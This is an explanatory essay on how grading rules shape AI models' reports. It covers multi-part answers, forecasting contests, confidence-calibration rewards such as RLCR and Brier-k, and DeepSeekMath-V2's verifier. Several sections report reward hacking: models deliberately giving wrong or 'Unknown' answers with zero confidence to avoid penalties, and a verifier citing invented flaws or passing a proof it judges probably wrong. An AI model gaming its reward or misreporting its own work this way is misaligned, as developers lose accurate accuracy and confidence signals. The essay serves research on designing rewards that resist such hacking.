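Each step down the table gains 0.05 points for every point of bonus. The first step loses 0.10 points on the separate parts, so it raises the total only if the bonus exceeds 2. The second loses 0.20, so it raises the total only if the bonus exceeds 4. The best report is therefore 111 when the bonus is below 2, any answer with two ones when it is between 2 and 4, and 000 when it is above 4.

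### When the likeliest combination is the honest answer

With a bonus of 5, the model does best by predicting that all three deliveries will be late. A customer waiting only for the first delivery reads "late" and makes other plans, even though, by the model's own estimate, the delivery will probably arrive on time. The customers waiting for the second and third deliveries make the same mistake.

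Dembczyński and colleagues proved that when an answer has m parts, with m greater than three, reporting the most likely combination instead of the most likely answer to each part can lower the expected share of right parts by almost (m − 2)/(m + 2). For ten questions, that is two thirds. Suppose a model considers twelve combinations about equally likely: all "no", all "yes", and the ten combinations with exactly one "no". If all "no" is very slightly the most likely, it is the best report under a pure all-or-nothing grader. But the model's probability that the true answer is "yes" is about 83% for each question, so by its own estimate about eight of the ten reported answers will be wrong on average.

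A defender of the bonus can reply that some users need exactly the joint mode. If a program runs only when three edits are all right, two good edits and a bad one are useless, so the model should propose the combination most likely to work. Statisticians call that combination the maximum a posteriori estimate. For such a user, part-by-part credit produces the misreport.

An all-or-nothing bonus can reward a model for giving an answer it thinks is probably wrong. Suppose two rival bidders want to buy a company, and nobody else is bidding. The model thinks that each will succeed with probability 0.31, and that neither will with probability 0.38. The grader asks whether the company will be sold, whether the first bidder will buy it, and whether the second will. The marginal modes, which are the most likely answers to each question separately, are "yes, no, no", because a sale has a probability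 of 0.62 and each bidder has only 0.31. Each of these answers is honest, but they can't all be right, because the company can't be sold unless one of the two bidders buys it. The joint mode, which is the most likely combination of answers, is "no, no, no", and it's right 38% of the time. Dembczyński and colleagues proved that giving the marginal modes instead of the joint mode always reduces the chance of getting everything right by less than 50 percentage points, but that the loss can come as close to 50 as one likes.

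The reply is sound when the question asks for the most likely combination and the reader knows this. It doesn't cover a bonus of 3 in the delivery example, where the best report might be 110. That report gives neither the most likely outcome for each delivery nor the most likely combination, so it is a misreport under either reading of the question. Which delivery the model calls late is also arbitrary, because all three answers with two ones score the same. Even when the model honestly reports the most likely combination, that combination can be improbable. The chance that all three deliveries are late is only 25%, and a user planning for that outcome ought to know this.

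Developers can choose a score between per-part credit and all-or-nothing credit. Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, object that Hamming loss is often close to zero even for a useless classifier, because most labels don't apply to most items, while subset 0/1 loss penalizes one mistake as much as many. They define a family of scores in which a developer sets how much credit each group of right answers earns. The family includes one point per part plus a bonus, and a point for every pair of right answers. With the pair score, 111 in the delivery example would have an expected score of 1.05, against 0.75 for 000, so rewarding answers that are right together may or may not pull the model away from the marginal modes, depending on which groups earn credit.

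Other forms of partial credit can favour an answer that matches neither mode. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) studies the F-measure, a score common in tasks such as finding names in a text. It is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the number of "yes" answers in the prediction plus the number in the truth. If neither the prediction nor the truth contains a "yes", the score is 1. Suppose the grader asks only whether each bidder will buy the company. Both modes are now "no, no", with an expected F-measure of 0.38. "Yes, yes" scores 2/3 whenever either bidder succeeds, for an expected 0.41. The model therefore does best by naming both bidders as buyers, even though it assigns zero probability to both buying the company.

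### Prizes for the best forecaster

A prize for the best forecaster also depends on a whole set of answers. Contest organizers typically add up a proper score, such as the negative Brier score, over all the questions and pay whoever has the highest total. Forecasters then want to maximize their chance of finishing first, which calls for different reports than maximizing their expected score would.

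*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8, and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 0.95 instead raises that to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens. The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.02.

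Real contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

When a contest has many forecasters, honest reports can disappear. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed contests in which all forecasters hold the same beliefs and care only about winning. They looked for equilibria, in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own reports. With enough forecasters, every report in the equilibria they studied is 0 or 1, so each forecaster predicts one combination of outcomes with certainty.

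Suppose 100 forecasters answering the merger questions share the model's beliefs. In one equilibrium, 42 of them report certainty in "yes, yes", 28 in "no, no", 27 in "no, yes" and 3 in "yes, no", matching the probabilities of the four combinations. Each forecaster then has a 1% chance of winning. Someone who honestly reported 0.45 and 0.69 would have no chance, because a competitor always has a perfect score. Readers could estimate how likely the merger was from all 100 reports together, but not from the winner's report alone.

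Contestants who expect to win have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the common belief that honesty pays once a contest has enough questions. One forecaster knows that each event has a 0.9 probability of going a certain way, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. If she reports 0.9 every time, she wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her. If she reports 0.7, she wins as long as fewer than 40% do. The cautious report lowers her expected score but makes her more likely to win, and adding more events doesn't make honesty the better choice.

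But the gain is tiny in practice. With 32 independent events, the honest expert would already lose fewer than one contest in a thousand. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay close to the truth when both have a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's report well.

Contestants who can see the standings may gamble or play safe depending on whether they are behind or ahead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes how its author, leading a tournament with a few games left, reported much more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones. The paper's remedy is to collect all forecasts in advance. That stops contestants from reacting to the standings, but it wouldn't help in the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, where both forecasters already report before anything has happened.

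These incentives matter for AI because developers rank forecasting models and keep the best. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that one hidden event often affects many questions. In a test about American politics in 2025, for example, many answers depend on who won the 2024 election. An honest model forecasting in September 2024 averages over both possible results. A model that treats one result as certain does worse on average but very well if it is right.

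The paper illustrates this with a long series of coin flips. Either every flip has a 2/3 chance of heads or every flip has a 1/3 chance, and the two cases are equally likely. One forecaster honestly reports a 1/2 chance of heads each time, another always reports 2/3, and a third always reports 1/3. The honest forecaster's average logarithmic score is −0.69 per flip in both cases. The other two get −0.64 if they guessed the bias correctly and −0.87 if they didn't, which averages about −0.75. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but one of the other two will almost certainly have the highest actual score.

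This can cause trouble even if no model is trying to win. If a developer tests many models with different biases, the top-ranked model will tend to be one whose overconfidence happened to fit the period. The paper found it unclear whether language models follow such strategies. It recommends testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that a single election can't decide every ranking.

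AI forecasters also compete for prizes based on rank. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed successful entrants in a quarterly forecasting-bot tournament that divides $50,000 among entrants by their bots' rank and performance. Dividing the money gives builders less reason to gamble than a single prize would. But Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argued that prizes for the top few places on the platform Metaculus still encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information.

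### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the only best report. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With n forecasters and a proper score R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she can improve her odds only by raising her own expected score, and under a proper score she does that by reporting honestly. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid probabilities, but it would distort reports as a gate does, because the total varies with the outcome.

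In the earlier example of the two forecasters, let R be 1 minus the Brier score. By her own beliefs, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. Exaggerating no longer improves her chance of winning, but greater skill would barely improve it either. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning.

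For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Honesty remains the best strategy only if news about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which rules out cases like the election.

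This version also needs many events. According to *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), the number required for n forecasters grows in proportion to n log n, so going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 takes about 300 times as many events. The method in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) needs only about three times as many for the same increase in forecasters. It draws one winner at the end, with odds that rise exponentially with total score, and guarantees only that reports will be close to honest.

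Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no significant contest that had used either method, which they attribute to organizers' reluctance to pick winners at random. Their alternative, which has no lottery, scores each forecaster against a weighted combination of the other forecasters' predictions. The weights are chosen to fit the actual outcomes, so that a lucky guess counts for less. In tests on real forecasting data, these scores predicted performance on new questions better than the usual ranking did. They have not proved that honesty is the best strategy under this method.

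## What happens when points for a right answer are added to a score for confidence?

Adding a contest prize to a proper score changes the best report. Developers who train models to state confidence in their answers also add to a proper score, by giving points for right answers. A model can't influence whether regulators approve a merger, but it does choose its own answer. If only its stated confidence counts, it can give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. Points for right answers can prevent this, but some ways of adding them distort the stated confidence, and others let the model score higher by answering wrong.

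### A bonus above a cut-off

Take a developer who wants decisive answers. The grader subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, and adds 0.1 if the answer is right and the confidence is at least 0.8. Let p be the model's chance of being right. If p is below 0.8, raising the stated confidence from p to 0.8 adds (0.8 − p)² to the expected penalty and brings in the bonus with probability p. Exaggerating therefore pays when

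0.1p > (0.8 − p)²,

which holds for every p from about 0.563 up to 0.8. At p = 0.6, for example, the exaggeration costs 0.04 and earns 0.06.

The model then never states 60% or 70%. If its beliefs are spread evenly over the affected range, the answers it wrongly labels 80% are right only about 68% of the time. Shrinking the bonus helps less than one might expect. With a bonus of 0.01, the model still reports 80% whenever its actual confidence is between about 71.5% and 80%, because the penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the full bonus becomes available as soon as the stated confidence reaches 80%.

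A matching penalty solves the problem. Let the grader also subtract 0.4 if the answer is wrong and the stated confidence is at least 0.8. Crossing the cut-off now brings an expected 0.1p − 0.4(1 − p), or 0.5 × (p − 0.8), which is positive only if p really is above 0.8. (Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed penalties in the same ratio for tests where a model may decline to answer.)

### One point for being right

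The simplest correctness reward ignores the stated confidence. RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues developed, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

Both of RLCR's guarantees follow from this formula. For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which makes the second term zero. Its expected score is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 0.45 chance of being right and another has 0.30, their expected scores are 0.20 and 0.09. An answer with no chance of being right, stated with zero confidence, scores 0.

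Without the point for a right answer, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right would expect a reward of −p(1 − p), which is negative unless the model is certain. It would do better on any uncertain question by deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model they had already trained for accuracy and training it further with the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its calibration was perfect.

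One point is exactly enough to offset an ordinary Brier score, but not a heavier one. If the penalty has weight k, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

p − k × p(1 − p) = p × [1 − k(1 − p)].

Deliberately failing has a higher expected score than trying to answer correctly when p, the model's chance of being right, is below 1 − 1/k. That threshold is 50% when k = 2, 75% when k = 4, and 20% when k = 1.25. When k is 1 or less, deliberate failure never scores higher.

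Developers still choose the weight. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives correctness and the Brier term separate weights in a reward that also includes several other terms. If those two were the only terms, k would be the Brier weight divided by the correctness weight.

Replacing the Brier score with log loss, the negative of the logarithmic score, preserves the first guarantee but not the second. To see why, let a right answer be worth λ points, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence q when right and when wrong. If the chance of being right rises slightly, the honest expected reward changes for two reasons. Some probability moves from a wrong answer to a right one, and the model adjusts its stated confidence. The adjustment has no first-order effect, because the old confidence was already the best one. The honest reward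 therefore changes at the rate

λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).

More skill always raises the expected score if a right answer never scores less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Let λ be the points for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer is right and wrong. The condition holds if λ is at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p. Under the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. Under log loss, it is log[(1 − p)/p], which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, and has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough. Even with 5 points for a right answer, a model can expect a higher score by failing deliberately when its chance of success is below about 2%.

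*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the weighted Brier reward Brier-k, so RLCR's reward is Brier-1. Log-1 gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the log loss. The table shows what an honest attempt earns on average under each reward. Deliberately failing with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

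| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier score only | Brier-1 (RLCR) | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The break-even chance is about 0.648 under Log-1 and 0.5 under Brier-2, so in theory Log-1 should lead a model to give up on more questions.

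### Which rewards keep the model trying?

Tan and colleagues work out the general case. A grader pays f(c) for a right answer stated with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They ask for three things. Higher confidence should raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Stating the true chance of being right should be the best report. And the reward for an honest report should rise with that chance, which they call "best effort". If f and g are smooth, a reward has all three properties (at least weakly, allowing ties) exactly when:

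1. there is a function h(c) with f′(c) = (c − 1) × h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c);
2. h(c) is never positive;
3. as c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

Here f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. Under the first condition, a small increase in stated confidence from 0.8 must lower the score for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the score for a right one. A model with exactly an 80% chance of being right then neither gains nor loses on average from the increase. The cut-off bonus broke this rule because it added points for right answers and subtracted none for wrong ones, and the matching penalty of 0.4 restored it.

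The second condition makes the reward favor accurate confidence. If a model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward changes with its stated confidence c at the rate (c − p) × h(c). If h is negative, the reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards, so p is the best report. If h were positive, p would be the worst report. If h is zero everywhere, the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, as in RLVR.

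The third condition rules out deliberate failure. It requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one when the model has almost no confidence. Since f can only rise and g can only fall as confidence increases, the same then holds at every confidence. Brier-1 only just meets the condition, because both answers earn 0 at zero confidence. Brier-2 fails it, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

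Every reward that meets the conditions can be built by adding up matched bets like the one at 0.8, one for each confidence level t, plus a fixed number of extra points for right answers if the developer wants them. The bet at level t applies only if the stated confidence is at least t. It adds a small amount to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts t/(1 − t) times that amount if the answer is wrong. For Brier-1, the amount added is proportional to 2(1 − t) and the amount subtracted is proportional to 2t.

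A score can penalize confident mistakes very harshly without rewarding deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues tested a "Brier-log hybrid" that gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's confidence. A wrong answer given with full confidence gets an infinite penalty, as under log loss. But right and wrong answers both score 0 at zero confidence, so a model never gains by answering wrong on purpose. The problem with log loss is that it penalizes right answers given with low confidence. The hybrid also satisfies the inequality that Damani and colleagues derived, although they stated their result for bounded scores.

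Another approach is to stop the confidence score from influencing the answer. Damani and colleagues started from a model trained for accuracy and applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response where the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas it had collapsed when the same reward was applied to the whole response. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise computes separate training signals for the reasoning and the confidence.

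That separation protects the answer, but whether the stated confidence is honest still depends on the score. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the share of right answers in a group of samples with whether this particular answer was right. Tan and colleagues point out that this score isn't proper. With equal weights and a large group that is right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is smallest at the more likely target, so the model does best by stating 85%.

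### Does RLCR keep accuracy in practice?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with RLVR and with RLCR, as baselines for their own method.

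The table compares the two methods. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Study | Model and test | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, RLVR | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | The same model, six unfamiliar datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
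| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | The same model, five unfamiliar datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| | Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

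Calibration improved in every row. Most of the improvement seems to come from the reward, not from asking the model to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

The results for accuracy are less clear. In the original experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on the kind of task the model had trained on. Lee and Lee found losses of 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 points. They were promoting a rival method, and their tests included harder competition problems, but a loss of 7 points is hard to dismiss.

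The loss doesn't contradict the theorem, which identifies the best policy but not how quickly training finds it. Under RLVR, a right answer always earns one point more than a wrong one. Under RLCR, it earns 2c more, where c is the stated confidence, so at 5% confidence the difference is only 0.1. RLCR therefore gives much less reinforcement than RLVR to a right answer on a hard question when the model's confidence is low. This may explain part of the loss, though neither study tested it.

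Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model answered "Unknown" so often because of a similarly weak training signal. Their shifted Brier score is the same formula as RLCR's reward, so here too the model could not raise its expected score by deliberately failing.

### What happens under rewards that make failure pay?

Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model. They first fine-tuned it briefly to teach it the answer format, then trained a separate copy for each combination of reward and dataset. Each copy trained for 500 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 questions per step. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that division can't explain the results.

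They sorted test questions by difficulty. For BigMath they used how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the problem, and for DeepMath a difficulty rating by GPT-4o. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions come with both necessary paragraphs, medium ones with one and hard ones with none. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Dataset and difficulty | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
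|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
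| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

On DeepMath, Brier-2 and Log-1, the two rewards that can reward failure, destroyed the model's ability to answer. On BigMath, Brier-2 did no visible harm, and Log-1 caused a drop of 1.5 to 6 points. Brier-1 stayed within about two points of correctness-only training everywhere. By the end of training under the harmful rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

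The results on HotpotQA-Modified come closest to what the theory predicts. Under Brier-2, accuracy fell by 16% of its original level on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, so the model gave up most often where it was least likely to succeed. Log-1, which has a higher break-even chance, reduced accuracy more at every level. Tan and colleagues warn that this selective failure is hard to debug. A developer may not notice it if overall accuracy rises during training.

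With the Brier score or log loss alone, accuracy was close to zero on all four datasets. Calibration figures wouldn't reveal this failure either. On BigMath, both models had a calibration error of 0.005, far lower than that of any model that answered the questions.

The rewards that meet Tan and colleagues' conditions mostly matched correctness-only training. The one clear exception was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath, where accuracy fell by 13 to 20 points, to 33.1% on easy questions, 22.6% on medium ones and 29.2% on hard ones. A model can't gain reward by deliberately failing under this hybrid. But at low confidence a right answer scores only about c more than a wrong one, half the difference under Brier-1, so the drop may be another case of a weak training signal.

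### Why is a hackable reward not always hacked?

Tan and colleagues call a reward hackable if it can reward deliberate failure more than an honest attempt. Log-1 is hackable, but its effects differed widely between experiments. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and must predict the next. With Log-1, the model gave the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With Brier-1, it was right 34.4% of the time. But when they trained with Log-1 on their HotpotQA questions, they saw no sign of deliberate failure, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for Brier-1. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model.

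One reason is that a model can learn only from what it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that training rewards or penalizes only the confidence values that appear in the model's own samples. If a model almost never gives up with zero confidence, the reward for doing so hardly affects it. In the toy task, the prompt gave the model the option of answering −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure, so the exploit was easy to find.

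On BigMath, the model did not learn the exploit of giving up, although doing so would have raised its average score from the first step. After the initial fine-tuning, it was right 25% of the time and overstated its chances of being right by about 70 percentage points. Under Brier-2, such answers score about −1.1 on average, while giving up scores 0. The model instead learned to solve more problems and state its confidence more accurately, and by the end it was scoring about 0.38.

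The break-even chances suggest a second reason. The model behaved more as if it had made a single decision for each dataset, though in theory it should decide question by question. Under Brier-2, that would have meant abandoning many hard BigMath problems, where it succeeds only about 32% of the time, and continuing to answer the DeepMath problems where its chance was above one half, but it did neither. With correctness-only training, accuracy was 67% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, above Brier-2's break-even point of 50%, and Brier-2 did no harm on either. Accuracy was about 45% on DeepMath and 42% on HotpotQA-Modified, below that point, and Brier-2 did serious harm on both. The same division holds for Log-1, whose break-even point is 65%.

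A model that can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones would behave this way, because it can only compare answering in general with giving up in general. Once it gives up on every question, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce. But the pattern comes from four datasets and one small model, and there is a counterexample. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA questions had paragraphs removed in much the same way as HotpotQA-Modified. With both paragraphs present, their 7-billion-parameter model kept 59.5% accuracy under Log-1, while Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model fell to 20.2%. The learning rates also differed by a factor of ten, and nobody has varied size and learning rate separately. Tan and colleagues leave exactly when hacking occurs to future work.

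Limiting the penalty is safer than relying on the model not to find the exploit. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the log loss to 1/log(202), or about 0.19, and set a minimum stated confidence of about 0.5%. A right answer then scores higher than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state. Accuracy matched that of correctness-only training on all four datasets, including DeepMath, where Log-1 had reduced accuracy to zero.

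Some developers may want a model to give up when its chance of success is below a certain threshold. Tan and colleagues note that abstaining can be more responsible than speculating if a false answer would spread. A hackable reward could in principle set that threshold, which would be 1 − 1/k for Brier-k. But it seems a poor tool for this, since in the experiments the model gave up far more often than the theory predicts on one dataset and far less often on another.

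### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Even when honesty is the best report, the shape of the reward determines which errors are cheap. Tan and colleagues compare rewards by how much a model loses when it overstates its chances and when it understates them. They constructed two families for this purpose, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, with a larger k giving a stronger lean. The table shows the expected loss for a model whose true chance is 0.7:

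| Reward | Stating 0.9 | Stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

An ideal forecaster would state 0.7 under all four. A real model misses its target somewhat, because it has limited capacity or hasn't finished learning, so it scores better if it misses in the direction with the smaller penalty.

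On BigMath, the model trained only for correctness overstated its chances of being right by 32 percentage points on average. The overstatement was 18 points with Overconfidence-1000, 4 with Overconfidence-4, 2 with Brier-1 and less than 1 with the hybrid. Underconfidence-4 made the model understate its chances by 4 points. This order is roughly as predicted, except that the hybrid was predicted to be the most underconfident.

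The penalty's asymmetry may not be the main cause of the largest differences. The model was very overconfident before reinforcement learning began, and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes the same exaggeration only about a tenth as much as Brier-1 does. A penalty that weak would leave much of the original overconfidence in place even if it were symmetrical. An experiment that held the average size of the penalty fixed and varied only its asymmetry would separate the two effects.

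### When the answer has several parts

These guarantees require a single answer that is either right or wrong. A compound answer meets this requirement if "right" means that every part is right. RLCR's reward is then an all-or-nothing grader, and by its second guarantee the model does best by giving the joint mode, which is the combination of answers most likely to be entirely right. In the merger example, that is "yes, yes", with a stated confidence of 0.42.

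Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, but a simple example shows that their guarantee fails when partial credit is allowed. Suppose a response has ten parts worth 0.1 points each, so a fully right response still earns one point. The model also states its confidence that all ten parts are right, and the grader subtracts the Brier score. The model is certain of nine parts and has an even chance of getting the tenth right. If it does its best and honestly states 0.5, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If it deliberately gets the tenth part wrong and states zero confidence, it scores 0.90.

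If the whole point were reserved for a fully right response, the honest attempt would have earned 0.25 and deliberate failure nothing. When the point is split, the model gives up only a tenth of it by spoiling one part, but still escapes the entire confidence penalty. If the model's chance on the tenth part is p, spoiling it loses 0.1p in expected credit and avoids an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so the model scores higher by spoiling it whenever p is below 0.9. Brier-10 has the same break-even chance, because the confidence penalty now has ten times the weight of the credit for the part that determines it. Cutting the penalty's weight to 0.1 would remove the incentive to spoil the part, but would also leave very little reward for stating an accurate confidence.

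## How should a model's assessment of its own answer be scored?

A model can assess its own answer briefly, by stating a confidence, or at more length, by checking its proof for errors or reporting whether it followed its instructions. The developer has to decide whether to reward the longer assessment and, if so, whether to add that reward to the reward for the answer.

If training doesn't reward a model's report on its own answer, the report's honesty depends largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that had learned to admit failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles, then trained it further with a reward for correct solutions only. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the random sampling. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures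 they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The admission rate rose from its starting level in ten runs and fell in the other ten.

Two AI companies have published ways of scoring a model's assessment of its own answer. DeepSeek adds the score for the assessment to the score for the answer, and OpenAI keeps the two scores separate.

### A verifier that could invent flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. No simple program can check such proofs, so they first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a mark. The mark is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians had marked the training proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and theirs, as long as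 it used the required format.

Only the mark counted, so the verifier could give a flawed proof the right mark, justify it with flaws that didn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a meta-verifier, a third model that judges whether the listed flaws are real and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. (The meta-verifier also supplied these quality figures, so part of the gain may come from fitting its particular errors.)

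Other models also often give the right mark for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 888 proofs that experts had analysed. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. Requiring sound reasons lowered balanced F1, which combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by an average of 9.0 points across all models.

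The multiplication works as a gate, so correctly rejecting a proof earns nothing unless the verifier also names the real error. Suppose the verifier estimates a 0.7 probability that a proof has a fatal error, but has a 40% chance of naming the real error if there is one. A mark of 0 then earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 on average. A mark of 1 earns 0.30 on average, the probability that the proof is correct, because a correct proof has no errors to name. The verifier therefore scores higher by passing a proof that is probably wrong by its own estimate. The mark no longer reflects that estimate, though a developer might accept this because a rejection that nobody can explain is of limited use.

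### One score for the proof and the self-analysis

When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to add a self-analysis with a mark of its own, and rewarded the whole response with

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta.

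R_format is 1 if both parts have the required form and 0 otherwise. R_Y is the verifier's mark for the proof. R_score is 1 minus the distance between the model's own mark and the verifier's, and R_meta is the quality of the self-analysis. If the format is right and the self-analysis is sound, the rewards are:

| Verifier's mark | Model marks itself 0 | Model marks itself 0.5 | Model marks itself 1 |
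|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The model earns the most in every row by giving its proof the same mark the verifier does. A better proof also earns more in every column, though this depends on the weights.

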